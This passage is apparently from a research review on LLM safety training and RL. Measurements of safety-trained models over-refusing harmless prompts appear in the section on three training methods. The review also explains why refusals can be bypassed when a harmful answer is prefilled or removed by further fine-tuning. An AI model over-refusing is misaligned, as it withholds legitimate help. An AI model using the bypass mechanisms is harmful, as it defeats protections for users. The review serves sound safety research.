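The researchers then tested the base models, which had no safety training. They supplied the opening words of a refusal and had each model write the rest. The table shows how often the result was harmful.

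| Opening words supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat versions gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time without any help. Five words were enough to make the base models about as safe on this test. The base models had evidently learned from pretraining text that people who apologise and decline rarely go on to give instructions.

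So safety training could succeed by changing only the first few tokens. To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers written by another model and measured, at each position, how far the chat model's prediction departs from the base model's:

$$D_t = \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

Here x is the harmful request and y is the harmful answer. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once some harmful text is in place, the chat model predicts the next token much as the base model would. Refusals that depend so heavily on their first few tokens can be bypassed or removed by further training.

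Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, shows the same pattern. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the divergence on harmful requests falls from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later.

Part of this decline is unrelated to safety. Bach and colleagues also counted the tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did. On harmful requests the count fell from 45 in the first positions to 35 later, and on ordinary instructions it fell from 30 to 25. Lin and colleagues had also found that base and post-trained models grow more alike as an ordinary answer goes on. A fair test of whether safety training is unusually shallow would compare the two declines, which are not very different on these counts (22% and 17%).

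The measurement also uses text that the chat model would almost never write. If a model reliably opens with a refusal, its predictions halfway through a harmful answer don't affect most users. The depth of safety training matters when a response starts without a refusal.

### Why later tokens teach so little

The loss for supervised fine-tuning offers an explanation. At each position, the network gives every token j a score z_j, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p_j. If the training example continues with token y, the loss at that position is −log p_y, and its gradient with respect to the scores is

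$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for all others. Training therefore pushes up the score of the right token with a strength of 1 − p_y. The push is 0.98 if the model gave that token a probability of 2%, and 0.03 if it gave it 97%. The model learns little from a token it already expects.

In a 30-token refusal, the base model might give the first three tokens probabilities of 2%, 10% and 60%, and each of the other 27 a probability of 97%. If the training push on each token is one minus its probability, the pushes add up to 2.28 for the first three tokens and 0.81 for the other 27. A tenth of the tokens then supplies about three quarters of the total, so training on the whole refusal would mostly change how it begins.

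Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn this into a theorem. They assume that after some position the base model gives every next token in the training answers a probability above 1 − ε. From this they derive a limit on how strongly the predictions at those later positions respond to a change in the weights θ:

$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})\| < C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

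C is a limit on how strongly the scores respond to the weights. When ε is small, later positions contribute little to the gradient of the SFT or DPO loss. The first update therefore barely changes the later predictions, so the assumption still roughly holds for the second update, and so on. After training, the model differs from its base mainly near the start of an answer. The proof requires the learning rate to shrink as the number of steps grows, so it covers only fairly light training.

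The assumption is much stronger than what Lyu and colleagues measured. They ran two Llama base models on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 50%. With ε at 0.5, the limit becomes C, which has no effect because the softmax step never amplifies a change in the scores that much. In the example above, 27 later tokens at 50% would supply about 86% of the total push.

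Lyu and colleagues reply that 50% is high for ordinary language, where many wordings mean the same thing. This is true, but the loss rewards the exact token in each example, so a token with a probability of 50% still produces a gradient. Averaged over many examples, the gradient for token j's score is p_j − q_j, where p_j is the model's probability for j and q_j is the share of examples that continue with j. Suppose half of the refusals say "help" at some point and half say "assist", and the base model already gives each a probability of 50%. Every example pushes the scores, but the pushes cancel. At the first token, nearly all examples share a word to which the base model gives a low probability, so the pushes add up. Once a refusal has begun, little is left to learn because the base model's probabilities already roughly match the frequencies in the training data, even where no single token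 is nearly certain.

Bach and colleagues argue instead that the learning signal weakens with position in any model that writes one token at a time, because early tokens influence all later predictions, while later ones depend on long chains of computation. This can't be the main cause, because pretraining uses the same loss and models still learn to predict text deep inside long documents. If position alone were responsible, changing the training data should not help much.

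When Qi and colleagues added training examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, the model diverged from its base at later positions too. They point out that people writing safety examples never produce this kind of answer, because it would be an odd thing to write. Reinforcement learning has the same gap because it rewards answers the model generates itself, and few of those start harmfully. If one answer in a thousand does, a run that samples 10,000 answers to harmful requests will include only about ten chances to learn what to do next.

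*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) supports this with a comparison of methods. It reports that supervised fine-tuning on such extended data moved the model further from its base, and more evenly across positions, than DPO did. DPO changed mainly the first few tokens, and it made safe continuations partway through a harmful answer less likely than before training. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on how much training raises the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

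Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that models trained on extended data recover less often as a harmful answer gets longer.

### The hypothesis that safety is one small switch

In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (ICLR 2026) apply the idea of superficial alignment to safety alone. They propose that safety training teaches an otherwise unsafe model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it. They treat this choice as an implicit yes-or-no classification and infer that a few of the model's components should be enough to perform it.

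To find these components, Li and Kim sorted the units of a network into four kinds: those critical to safety, those critical to usefulness, those that serve both, and redundant ones. Freezing certain safety-critical units let a model learn new tasks while keeping its safe behaviour. They also used the redundant units for safety training, which reduced the harm to other abilities. They conclude that safety works at the level of single neurons. According to an online summary of the paper, about 1.3% of neurons are needed.

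Other researchers have also traced safety to small parts of a network. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem cite one study that attributes safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and another in which 5% of neurons account for over 90% of the safety effect.

However, a neuron whose removal stops refusals might only pass on the result of a large and complicated computation in earlier layers. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly argues that finding localised components shows that some refusal behaviour is modular, but does not show that safety as a whole is an added filter.

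*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tests whether refusals depend on reasoning by disabling the attention heads that matter most for it. The models became much worse at reasoning but kept refusing harmful requests. The paper concludes that refusals are superficial and that the model doesn't understand why a request is harmful. The finding is useful, but the conclusion goes too far, because recognising a plain request for a weapon may not require multi-step reasoning. A more informative experiment would use requests whose harm only becomes clear after some thought.

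Li and Kim (2025) don't regard the weakness as permanent. In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, they blame developers for assuming that a model will learn to judge safety implicitly during training. In a press release from NC State, their university, Li calls for techniques that let models keep re-evaluating throughout a response whether its direction is safe or unsafe.

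### Three ways to train the same refusal

If shallowness comes from how developers train refusals, different methods should produce different refusals. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* by applying three training methods to three base models, each with 8 or 9 billion weights. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The second, reasoning-augmented SFT, used examples that explain why a request is safe or harmful before answering it. The third was ORPO, a form of preference optimisation that needs no reference model.

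Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO used a different set of 11,179 prompts because it needs a rejected answer for each one.

Nguyen and colleagues then measured how often each model gave harmful answers to 2,000 adversarial requests from the WildJailbreak dataset and to 420 prompts based on StrongREJECT, which mixes plain and disguised requests. They also measured over-refusal, the share of 250 harmless but alarming-looking prompts that the model refused.

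| Model and training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Reasoning-augmented SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Reasoning-augmented SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
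| ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Reasoning-augmented SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Ordinary SFT did worst overall. Llama trained this way refused 59.6% of the harmless prompts and still answered 47.8% of the harmful ones from WildJailbreak. Because it made both errors so often, it was probably reacting more to alarming words than to harm.

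ORPO had the lowest rate of harmful answers in all six comparisons, although its lead over reasoning-augmented SFT for Qwen on StrongREJECT is too small to be meaningful. These figures contradict a summary in the paper's appendix, which credits reasoning with the strongest reduction. But ORPO also used different prompts, which may explain some of its lead, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function. Reasoning-augmented SFT caused less over-refusal than ordinary SFT in every model, and almost none in Gemma.

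The methods also changed the models' internal representations differently. Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction at each layer, much as Du and colleagues had. Each method moved this direction away from the base model's. In all three models, the directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning-augmented SFT.

After SFT and ORPO, the direction in Llama and Qwen was largest in the middle-to-late layers, roughly 22 to 30, and then shrank. After reasoning-augmented SFT, it grew gradually through the network. The gradual growth might occur because a model trained to reason first hasn't yet settled on an answer when the prompt ends, but the Llama version still showed it despite often skipping the written reasoning on plainly harmful requests.

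Activation patching gave a less tidy picture. The researchers replaced a layer's activations on a harmful prompt with those from a harmless one, and measured how far this moved the model from refusing to complying. The strongest effects were in the late layers after every method. Within those layers, the components differed:

- In Llama after SFT, the most influential component was one attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal (an effect of −0.33). After reasoning-augmented SFT it was the MLP in layer 31, which supported refusal (+0.90). After ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs.
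- In Gemma, SFT and ORPO gave all the tested components similar effects, between +0.24 and +0.47. Reasoning-augmented SFT gave uneven ones, mostly in MLPs.
- In Qwen, MLPs dominated after all three methods.

Nguyen and colleagues say that reasoning supervision distributes refusal more widely. The gradual growth of the refusal direction fits this description, but in Llama, reasoning supervision also left one MLP with a far larger effect than any component had after SFT. Whether refusal counts as concentrated therefore depends on the measurement.

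They then tried to correct the models by steering them towards refusal. In Gemma after reasoning-augmented SFT, steering at the layers where the direction was largest cut the rate of harmful answers on a WildJailbreak sample by 18.8 percentage points. Steering at the layers with the largest patching effects cut it by only 5.8 points. Those layers come later in the network, so a change there has fewer layers left to act through. In Llama, by contrast, steering severely damaged general ability. After SFT, accuracy on 200 knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5% under mild steering and to zero under stronger steering.

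From these results the researchers derive what they call a trilemma between three goals: refusals that don't depend on a few components, safety gains that leave other abilities intact, and behaviour that developers can correct with small, targeted edits. None of the methods achieved all three. ORPO made Gemma's refusals well distributed but hard to correct, and caused over-refusal. Gemma was easier to correct after reasoning-augmented SFT, but writing out its deliberation takes extra computing time with every answer.

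The study can't establish that no method could have all three properties, as the word "trilemma" suggests, because it covers only nine models of similar size and includes no reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. Nguyen and colleagues also found that 7% of the harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same Gemma checkpoint, so small differences in their results mean little. But the gaps between methods are large and appear in more than one model, which is good evidence that "safety training" covers more than one mechanism. The results don't show how many tokens into an answer each method reaches, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure divergence along the answer.

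### Moving the decision into the reasoning

Reasoning-based safety training gives the model something to learn beyond the first words. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, begin with supervised fine-tuning on examples that assess a request, identify and justify any malicious intent, refuse, and suggest something safer. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward that combines four scores from a grading model:

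$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + \alpha_1 R_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha_2 R_{\text{consistent}} + \alpha_3 R_{\text{useful}}$$

The scores measure whether the reasoning contains an explicit safety assessment, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer is useful. The coefficients α weight the scores. A bare "I cannot" would score low on safety assessment and usefulness.

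Sun and colleagues report that token-level divergence stays high throughout responses on safety data and low on general data. In Llama 2, by contrast, divergence peaks early in the response. But Sun and colleagues are testing their own method, and a new format alone would cause some of the divergence. A model that now writes a five-part safety assessment differs from its earlier version at many positions, whether or not it has become better at judging requests.

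Divergence from the base model is easy to produce, even without further training. Bach and colleagues penalised the tokens that the base model favoured while Llama 3.1 8B was writing. The divergence rose to between 6 and 10 throughout the answer, and scores on most general tests barely changed. High divergence late in an answer therefore shows that a model has moved away from its base there, but not necessarily that it understands harm better.

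*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains the model to assess the user's intent first and then write an explicit decision token, which determines the kind of response that follows. The divergence between the safety-trained and untrained models was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision, and then gradually vanished. The gradient argument predicts this, because once the model has written the decision, the rest of the response follows from it and training has little left to change. The method therefore still has a short critical stretch, but it comes after the model has begun assessing the user's intent.

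Reasoning can also weaken a refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used probes to predict, at each point in a reasoning model's chain of thought, whether the model would refuse. In several models with incomplete safety training, the signal for refusal fell steeply over the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. The researchers traced the fall to a small set of attention heads that suppress refusal. These models apparently had the basis for a refusal while reasoning but lost it before answering, so adding a reasoning stage isn't enough to produce a refusal unless the answer depends on that reasoning.

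### Recognising harm without refusing it

That result suggests that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. (They are not the Zhao and colleagues who tested the URIAL prompt.) They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template that follows it.

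They examined the models' mistakes. At the end of the request, the activations for harmful requests that a model answered resembled those for other harmful requests, and the activations for harmless requests that it refused resembled those for other harmless ones. At the end of the template, the activations instead grouped by whether the model would refuse. So the models often represented correctly whether a request was harmful and then responded wrongly.

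The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1. In Llama 3, adding either direction to harmless requests caused refusals, up to 94% of the time for harmfulness and 100% for refusal. To separate the two effects, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" or "No". A model that judged the request harmful should then answer "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse would favour "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

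This is strong evidence that the two directions do different jobs. It also fits the poor transfer of the refusal direction from base models.

The harmfulness signal is accurate enough to be useful. The researchers turned it into a filter and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe requests. On harmless requests that the chat models had wrongly refused, the filter was right 78.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 84.4% for Llama Guard. But some disguised requests lowered the harmfulness signal, so the error occurred before the model decided whether to refuse.

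Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness signal hardly changed after further training had taught models to accept harmful requests. They take this as support for the view that such training mainly affects the surface. But they found that the refusal representation also changed little, even though the models had stopped refusing. The training may have stopped these representations from affecting the answer. The experiments also don't show where the models' ability to recognize harm comes from, because they include only chat models. A base model needs some notion of harm to predict arguments and news reports, and safety training may have made it more precise.

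Researchers disagree about whether a model still recognizes a request as harmful once it has started to answer it. In *From Shallow to Deep* (2026), the accuracy of a probe trained at the start of the answer fell to slightly above chance later in the answer. The paper interprets this as a collapse of the model's grasp of the user's intent. But a probe detects information only in the form it was trained on, so its accuracy could also fall if the information were still present in a different form.

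Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is what happens. Partway through an answer, they inserted the template tokens that normally open an assistant's turn, and trained probes on the activations there. In many model families, these probes distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy, while probes on the last token of the answer itself did clearly worse. With the template tokens in place, models with good safety training also often began to refuse, so they could use the information as well as store it. The task does get easier as an answer goes on, because the harmful text is already there. Even so, a model that continues a harmful answer often still represents the harm internally, but its safety training has linked refusal to the start of a turn, so refusal isn't triggered in the middle of one.

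### A property of the recipe

Safety training can fairly be called "shallow" when every example refuses from the first word and no example or reward deals with an answer that has already gone wrong. Many chat models of 2023 and 2024 seem to have been trained this way, and the pattern in Llama 3.1 suggests that the practice didn't end with them. But the term doesn't fit safety training in general. With suitable data, the same SFT loss reaches further into an answer, and the results of preference optimisation range from an early peak under DPO to Gemma's widely distributed refusals under ORPO.

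Part of the finding probably applies to every recipe. As the surface view holds, the text that follows a decision about whether to refuse comes largely from what pretraining taught. A base model is already good at continuing whatever has begun, and training changes a model little where its predictions already match the data. This will still be true if developers place the decision later, base it on written reasoning or train the model to reconsider it.

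The surface-layer view is less convincing as an account of how a model decides whether to refuse. A refusal needs only a few tokens to begin, and perhaps only a few neurons to trigger, but the model must also recognize which requests to refuse, and models that over-refuse do this poorly. Ordinary SFT taught Llama to produce refusals without teaching it to tell questions that only sound dangerous from ones that are. Gemma learned that distinction much better from examples that explained their reasons, with an over-refusal rate of 0.8% instead of 36.0%, but it still answered 38.6% of the adversarial requests.

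## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones more likely

Base models can already finish a refusal that someone else has begun. Researchers ask whether these models can also already solve the mathematics and programming problems that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards seems to teach. This training clearly raises a model's scores in both subjects. It might teach the model to solve problems it could not solve before, or make it reliably solve problems it previously solved only occasionally.

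The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time solves it in 64 tries about 96% of the time, because the chance of 64 failures in a row is 0.95⁶⁴, or just under 4%. Researchers don't know p, so they draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers picked from the n include a correct one:

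$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With two correct answers out of 128, pass@64 is 75%.

Averaged over many problems, pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, and after training it solves eight of them 90% of the time and never solves the other two. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 72%, while its average pass@64 falls from 96% to 80%.

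A score of zero doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will usually fail in all 256 attempts of a test.

### Three meanings of a new ability

People who argue about this often run together three different claims about what training adds:

- **A new elementary skill.** The model learns a step it could not do at all, such as adding 3 to a digit under an unfamiliar rule.
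- **A new combination of old skills.** The model could already do each step separately, and learns to put them together.
- **Reliable use of a rare skill.** The model already produced whole solutions occasionally, and learns to produce them most of the time.

If the starting model solves a problem when given a large number of attempts, k, training has at most made a rare success reliable. If it fails at every k that researchers try, they still need to test the individual steps separately to tell whether training added a new elementary skill or a new combination of existing skills.

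### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts (k) at each problem. For mathematics, it used the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion weights), and public versions that other groups had trained directly from these with reinforcement learning. The starting models for programming and image questions had already been instruction-tuned.

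The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems. They tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

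| Training steps | New olympiad problems, pass@1 | New olympiad problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain at k = 1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, the score on the new olympiad problems rose by about 3 points at k = 1 and fell by more than 4 at k = 256. Three of the six training algorithms compared ended slightly above the base model at k = 256 on these problems. So longer training did reduce coverage, but the first large improvement didn't require that loss.

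They also listed which problems each model could solve. Of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a set of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the base model also solved.

Yue and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning narrows a model onto solutions it already had. This fits the exact solution for KL-regularised training, which only reweights answers the reference model can give, and the fact that the model learns from its own attempts. They also tested a 7-billion-weight model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek's R1, and it scored higher than its base model at every k. A network of that size can evidently learn to do more than reinforcement learning had taught it.

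Their claim that *all* the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model goes further than the evidence. They support it by showing that, on two AIME problems, the base model assigned a high average probability to the tokens in the trained model's answers. But an average can be high even when a few tokens are unlikely, and the Qwen team's swapping experiment suggests that a few tokens can determine whether a solution works. The pass@k results are much better evidence, and they mainly test whether training made rare successes reliable.

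### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A base model given 1,024 attempts at a problem may reach some answers by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. It compared Qwen2.5 32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. A smaller reasoning model judged each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

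The base model caught up again under the ordinary measure, but under the stricter one the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the base model's training data ends. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and on AMC23, another competition set, where the base model soon found sound solutions. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

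They also explain why a reward for the answer alone can favour sound reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α and faulty reasoning with probability β, and the model reasons soundly in a share s of its attempts. GRPO, the training algorithm, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. Before GRPO rescales these differences, their averages are

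$$\text{sound: } (1-s)(\alpha-\beta), \qquad \text{faulty: } -s(\alpha-\beta)$$

With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and s = 0.2, a sound attempt scores 0.64 above the group's average and a faulty one 0.16 below it. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, though it still rewards each lucky guess. The argument doesn't show that the sound reasoning is new, because the model can learn from it only if s is already above zero.

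Lucky guesses can't account for everything Yue and colleagues found. A program is unlikely to pass a set of tests by chance, and the starting models overtook the trained ones in programming too. Yue and colleagues also read the responses that reached the correct answer on the hardest AIME problems their 7-billion-weight models solved. They found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge for the base model, and for four of six for the trained one. This very small sample gives no sign that the base model relied on guessing more than the trained one did. Lucky guessing probably explains part of the crossover on AIME, and much less of it elsewhere.

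### Longer training

A second reply is that the training was too short and too narrow. Liu, Diao and colleagues made this case in *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that training can extend what a model solves on tasks where the base model does poorly, particularly two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had kept to one subject, such as mathematics, and ended before the models could explore much. But the team also acknowledged some loss of capacity as measured by pass@k.

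The falling pass@256 in the table doesn't refute this, because that model trained only on mathematics and for only 450 steps. It does show that more steps alone aren't enough. If ProRL is right, the variety of tasks and the base model's weakness on them also matter.

Later measurements give a more modest picture of what such training adds in mathematics and physics. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with their starting points, which could all already write long chains of reasoning. Yang split each gain at k = 1 into three parts:

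$$\Delta\,\text{pass@1} = F + P + R$$

F is the gain from finishing more answers before the token limit. If a model used to finish 60% of its answers and now finishes 90%, and half of the finished answers are right in both cases, its score rises from 30% to 45% without any improvement in its reasoning. P, for reliability, is the gain from being right more often once finished. R, which Yang calls reach, is the gain from solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time. Yang subtracts from R the problems that only the starting model could solve, since either model can miss a problem by bad luck.

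Under limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. For ProRL v2, a later ProRL model, finishing accounted for the whole gain on physics at the 8,000-token limit used in its training. Where the starting models already had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and 3.5% of these held up when Yang drew new samples or read the solutions.

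Eight attempts are few, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight about two-thirds of the time. That would normally make reach look too large, so the small value measured is stronger evidence that reach is small. But the comparison leaves out the puzzles on which ProRL reported its expansion, and the main physics set contained only problems that one 8-billion-weight model could sometimes solve. Yang checked another 671 physics problems without that filter. The results are strong evidence that most released models of this kind have learned reliability and economy in mathematics and physics. They don't rule out new abilities in subjects where the starting model was weak.

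### Problems the starting model never solved

Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by coloured tape. The prompt explained the language, which no model could have seen in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept only tapes that contained a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through post-training, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

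Ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve the model, because every attempt failed and earned the same reward of zero. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This soon stopped helping, and the model still solved almost no puzzles completely. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly, until it solved all the test puzzles. The model made 768 attempts per step, so even a success rate of 0.01% would have given it about 35 successes to learn from over those 450 steps.

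This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that training can only select among solutions a model already gives at a practical k. It tests a new combination of skills more than a new elementary skill, since the model could already follow the rules well enough to pass some tests. The same recipe failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit never led to a complete solution. A model trained on simulations of bouncing balls could combine separately learned features in 60% to 70% of cases for some pairs, but its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of idea.

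*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tests four training methods, including one with rewards for progress, on a puzzle that uses a network of paths leading out from a centre. With ten paths of ten points, the base model never sampled a correct solution, and its success rate stayed at zero under all four methods. On a smaller network with three paths of three points, the base model succeeded about 20% of the time, and it learned the task with every method.

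Reinforcement learning can also improve results at large k when the starting model already solves most of the problems. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-weight model wrote formal specifications for programs. After reinforcement learning it solved 96.3% of the problems within 256 attempts, while the supervised model it started from solved 85.7%. Only the trained model solved 33 of the problems, and only its predecessor solved one. This is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found on AIME. The comparison didn't test the separate steps, so it doesn't show whether the 33 solutions were new combinations or very rare successes.

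### Counting the successes that training can learn from

A rare solution spreads or disappears depending on how often it turns up during training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this in very small models pretrained on 9 million simple games. In one game, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. The researchers varied how often the pretraining games showed a player switching to the hammer in time.

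When the switch appeared in one in 23 such decisions, most training runs learned it. When it appeared in one in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and training reduced the small probability the model had given the hammer by a quarter to a half. This is the narrowing that Yue and colleagues describe, but here the researchers knew exactly what pretraining had taught.

They could predict which runs would succeed by counting groups. In GRPO, a model makes N attempts at the same problem, and the group can teach the new action only if at least one attempt uses it and wins. If an attempt in group i does so with probability pᵢ, the expected number of useful groups is

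$$E = \sum_i \big[1-(1-p_i)^N\big]$$

Each term is pass@N, counting only wins by the new action. A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch with 10 useful groups, a 50% chance with about 35, and a 90% chance with 80. With 16 attempts per group, a run would need about 2,200 groups for a 50% chance if the success rate were one in a thousand, and more than 2 million if it were one in a million.

The switch had been missed by 90 runs, but 15 of 20 runs learned it with four to eight times as much training, almost exactly as predicted. This helps explain the disagreement between Yue and colleagues and the ProRL team, because the same rare behaviour can fade in a short run but become dominant in a long one. The figure of 35 won't apply to large models, because it changed with the learning rate and model size even in these experiments.

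The experiment tests reliable use of a rare skill, but the model also learned to use the skill in cases where it had not succeeded during training. The model usually learned to switch for all nine rules or for none. In one run, it never tried the hammer on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

### What the base model predicts

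*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) separates the three claims within a single experiment. It proposes measuring two things before reinforcement learning begins. One is full-solution support, which is how often the model already produces a complete solution within a practical number of attempts. The other is primitive coverage, which is the model's accuracy on the step of the solution it performs least reliably.

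When both are high, Qu expects training to make solutions the model already gives more likely. If the model can do the steps but rarely produces a whole solution, its problem is combining them. If it lacks a step, it probably needs other training first.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G. Each model first received different supervised training, and then all of them received the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completely correct solutions.

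| Model and preparation | F / G alone | Pass@1 before | Pass@64 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, F only | 100% / 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, F and 300 combinations | 97% / 0% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 17.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, F and G | 100% / 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 1B, F and G | 100% / 100% | 0% | 0% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, F, G and 100 combinations | 100% / 100% | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
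| Qwen3 1.7B, F, G and 300 combinations | 100% / 100% | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |

Reinforcement learning did not teach the missing elementary skill to models that had learned only F, in any of the three model families Qu used. When models knew F and G separately and had to learn to combine them, the Qwen models learned nothing, while Gemma improved a great deal. The last row mostly tests how reliably the model uses an ability it already had.

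Before training, Gemma had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts, but Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 *training* problems at least once. Those few successes seem to have been enough for reinforcement learning to build on. To predict what reinforcement learning will do, researchers should therefore check whether the model ever solves the problems it will train on, using about as many attempts as the training will make.

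The evidence is stronger for full-solution support than for primitive coverage as a predictor. Qu concedes that the experiments don't yet show that primitive coverage adds anything to full-solution support. One row in the table counts against testing steps separately, because a model that had seen G only within combinations scored 0% on G alone but still used it in some complete solutions. Qu also cites earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, in which models that had learned two functions separately then learned, through reinforcement learning, to apply one to the result of the other. Models can evidently learn combinations, but knowing the parts doesn't guarantee that they will.

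### Reinforcement learning in the middle of pretraining

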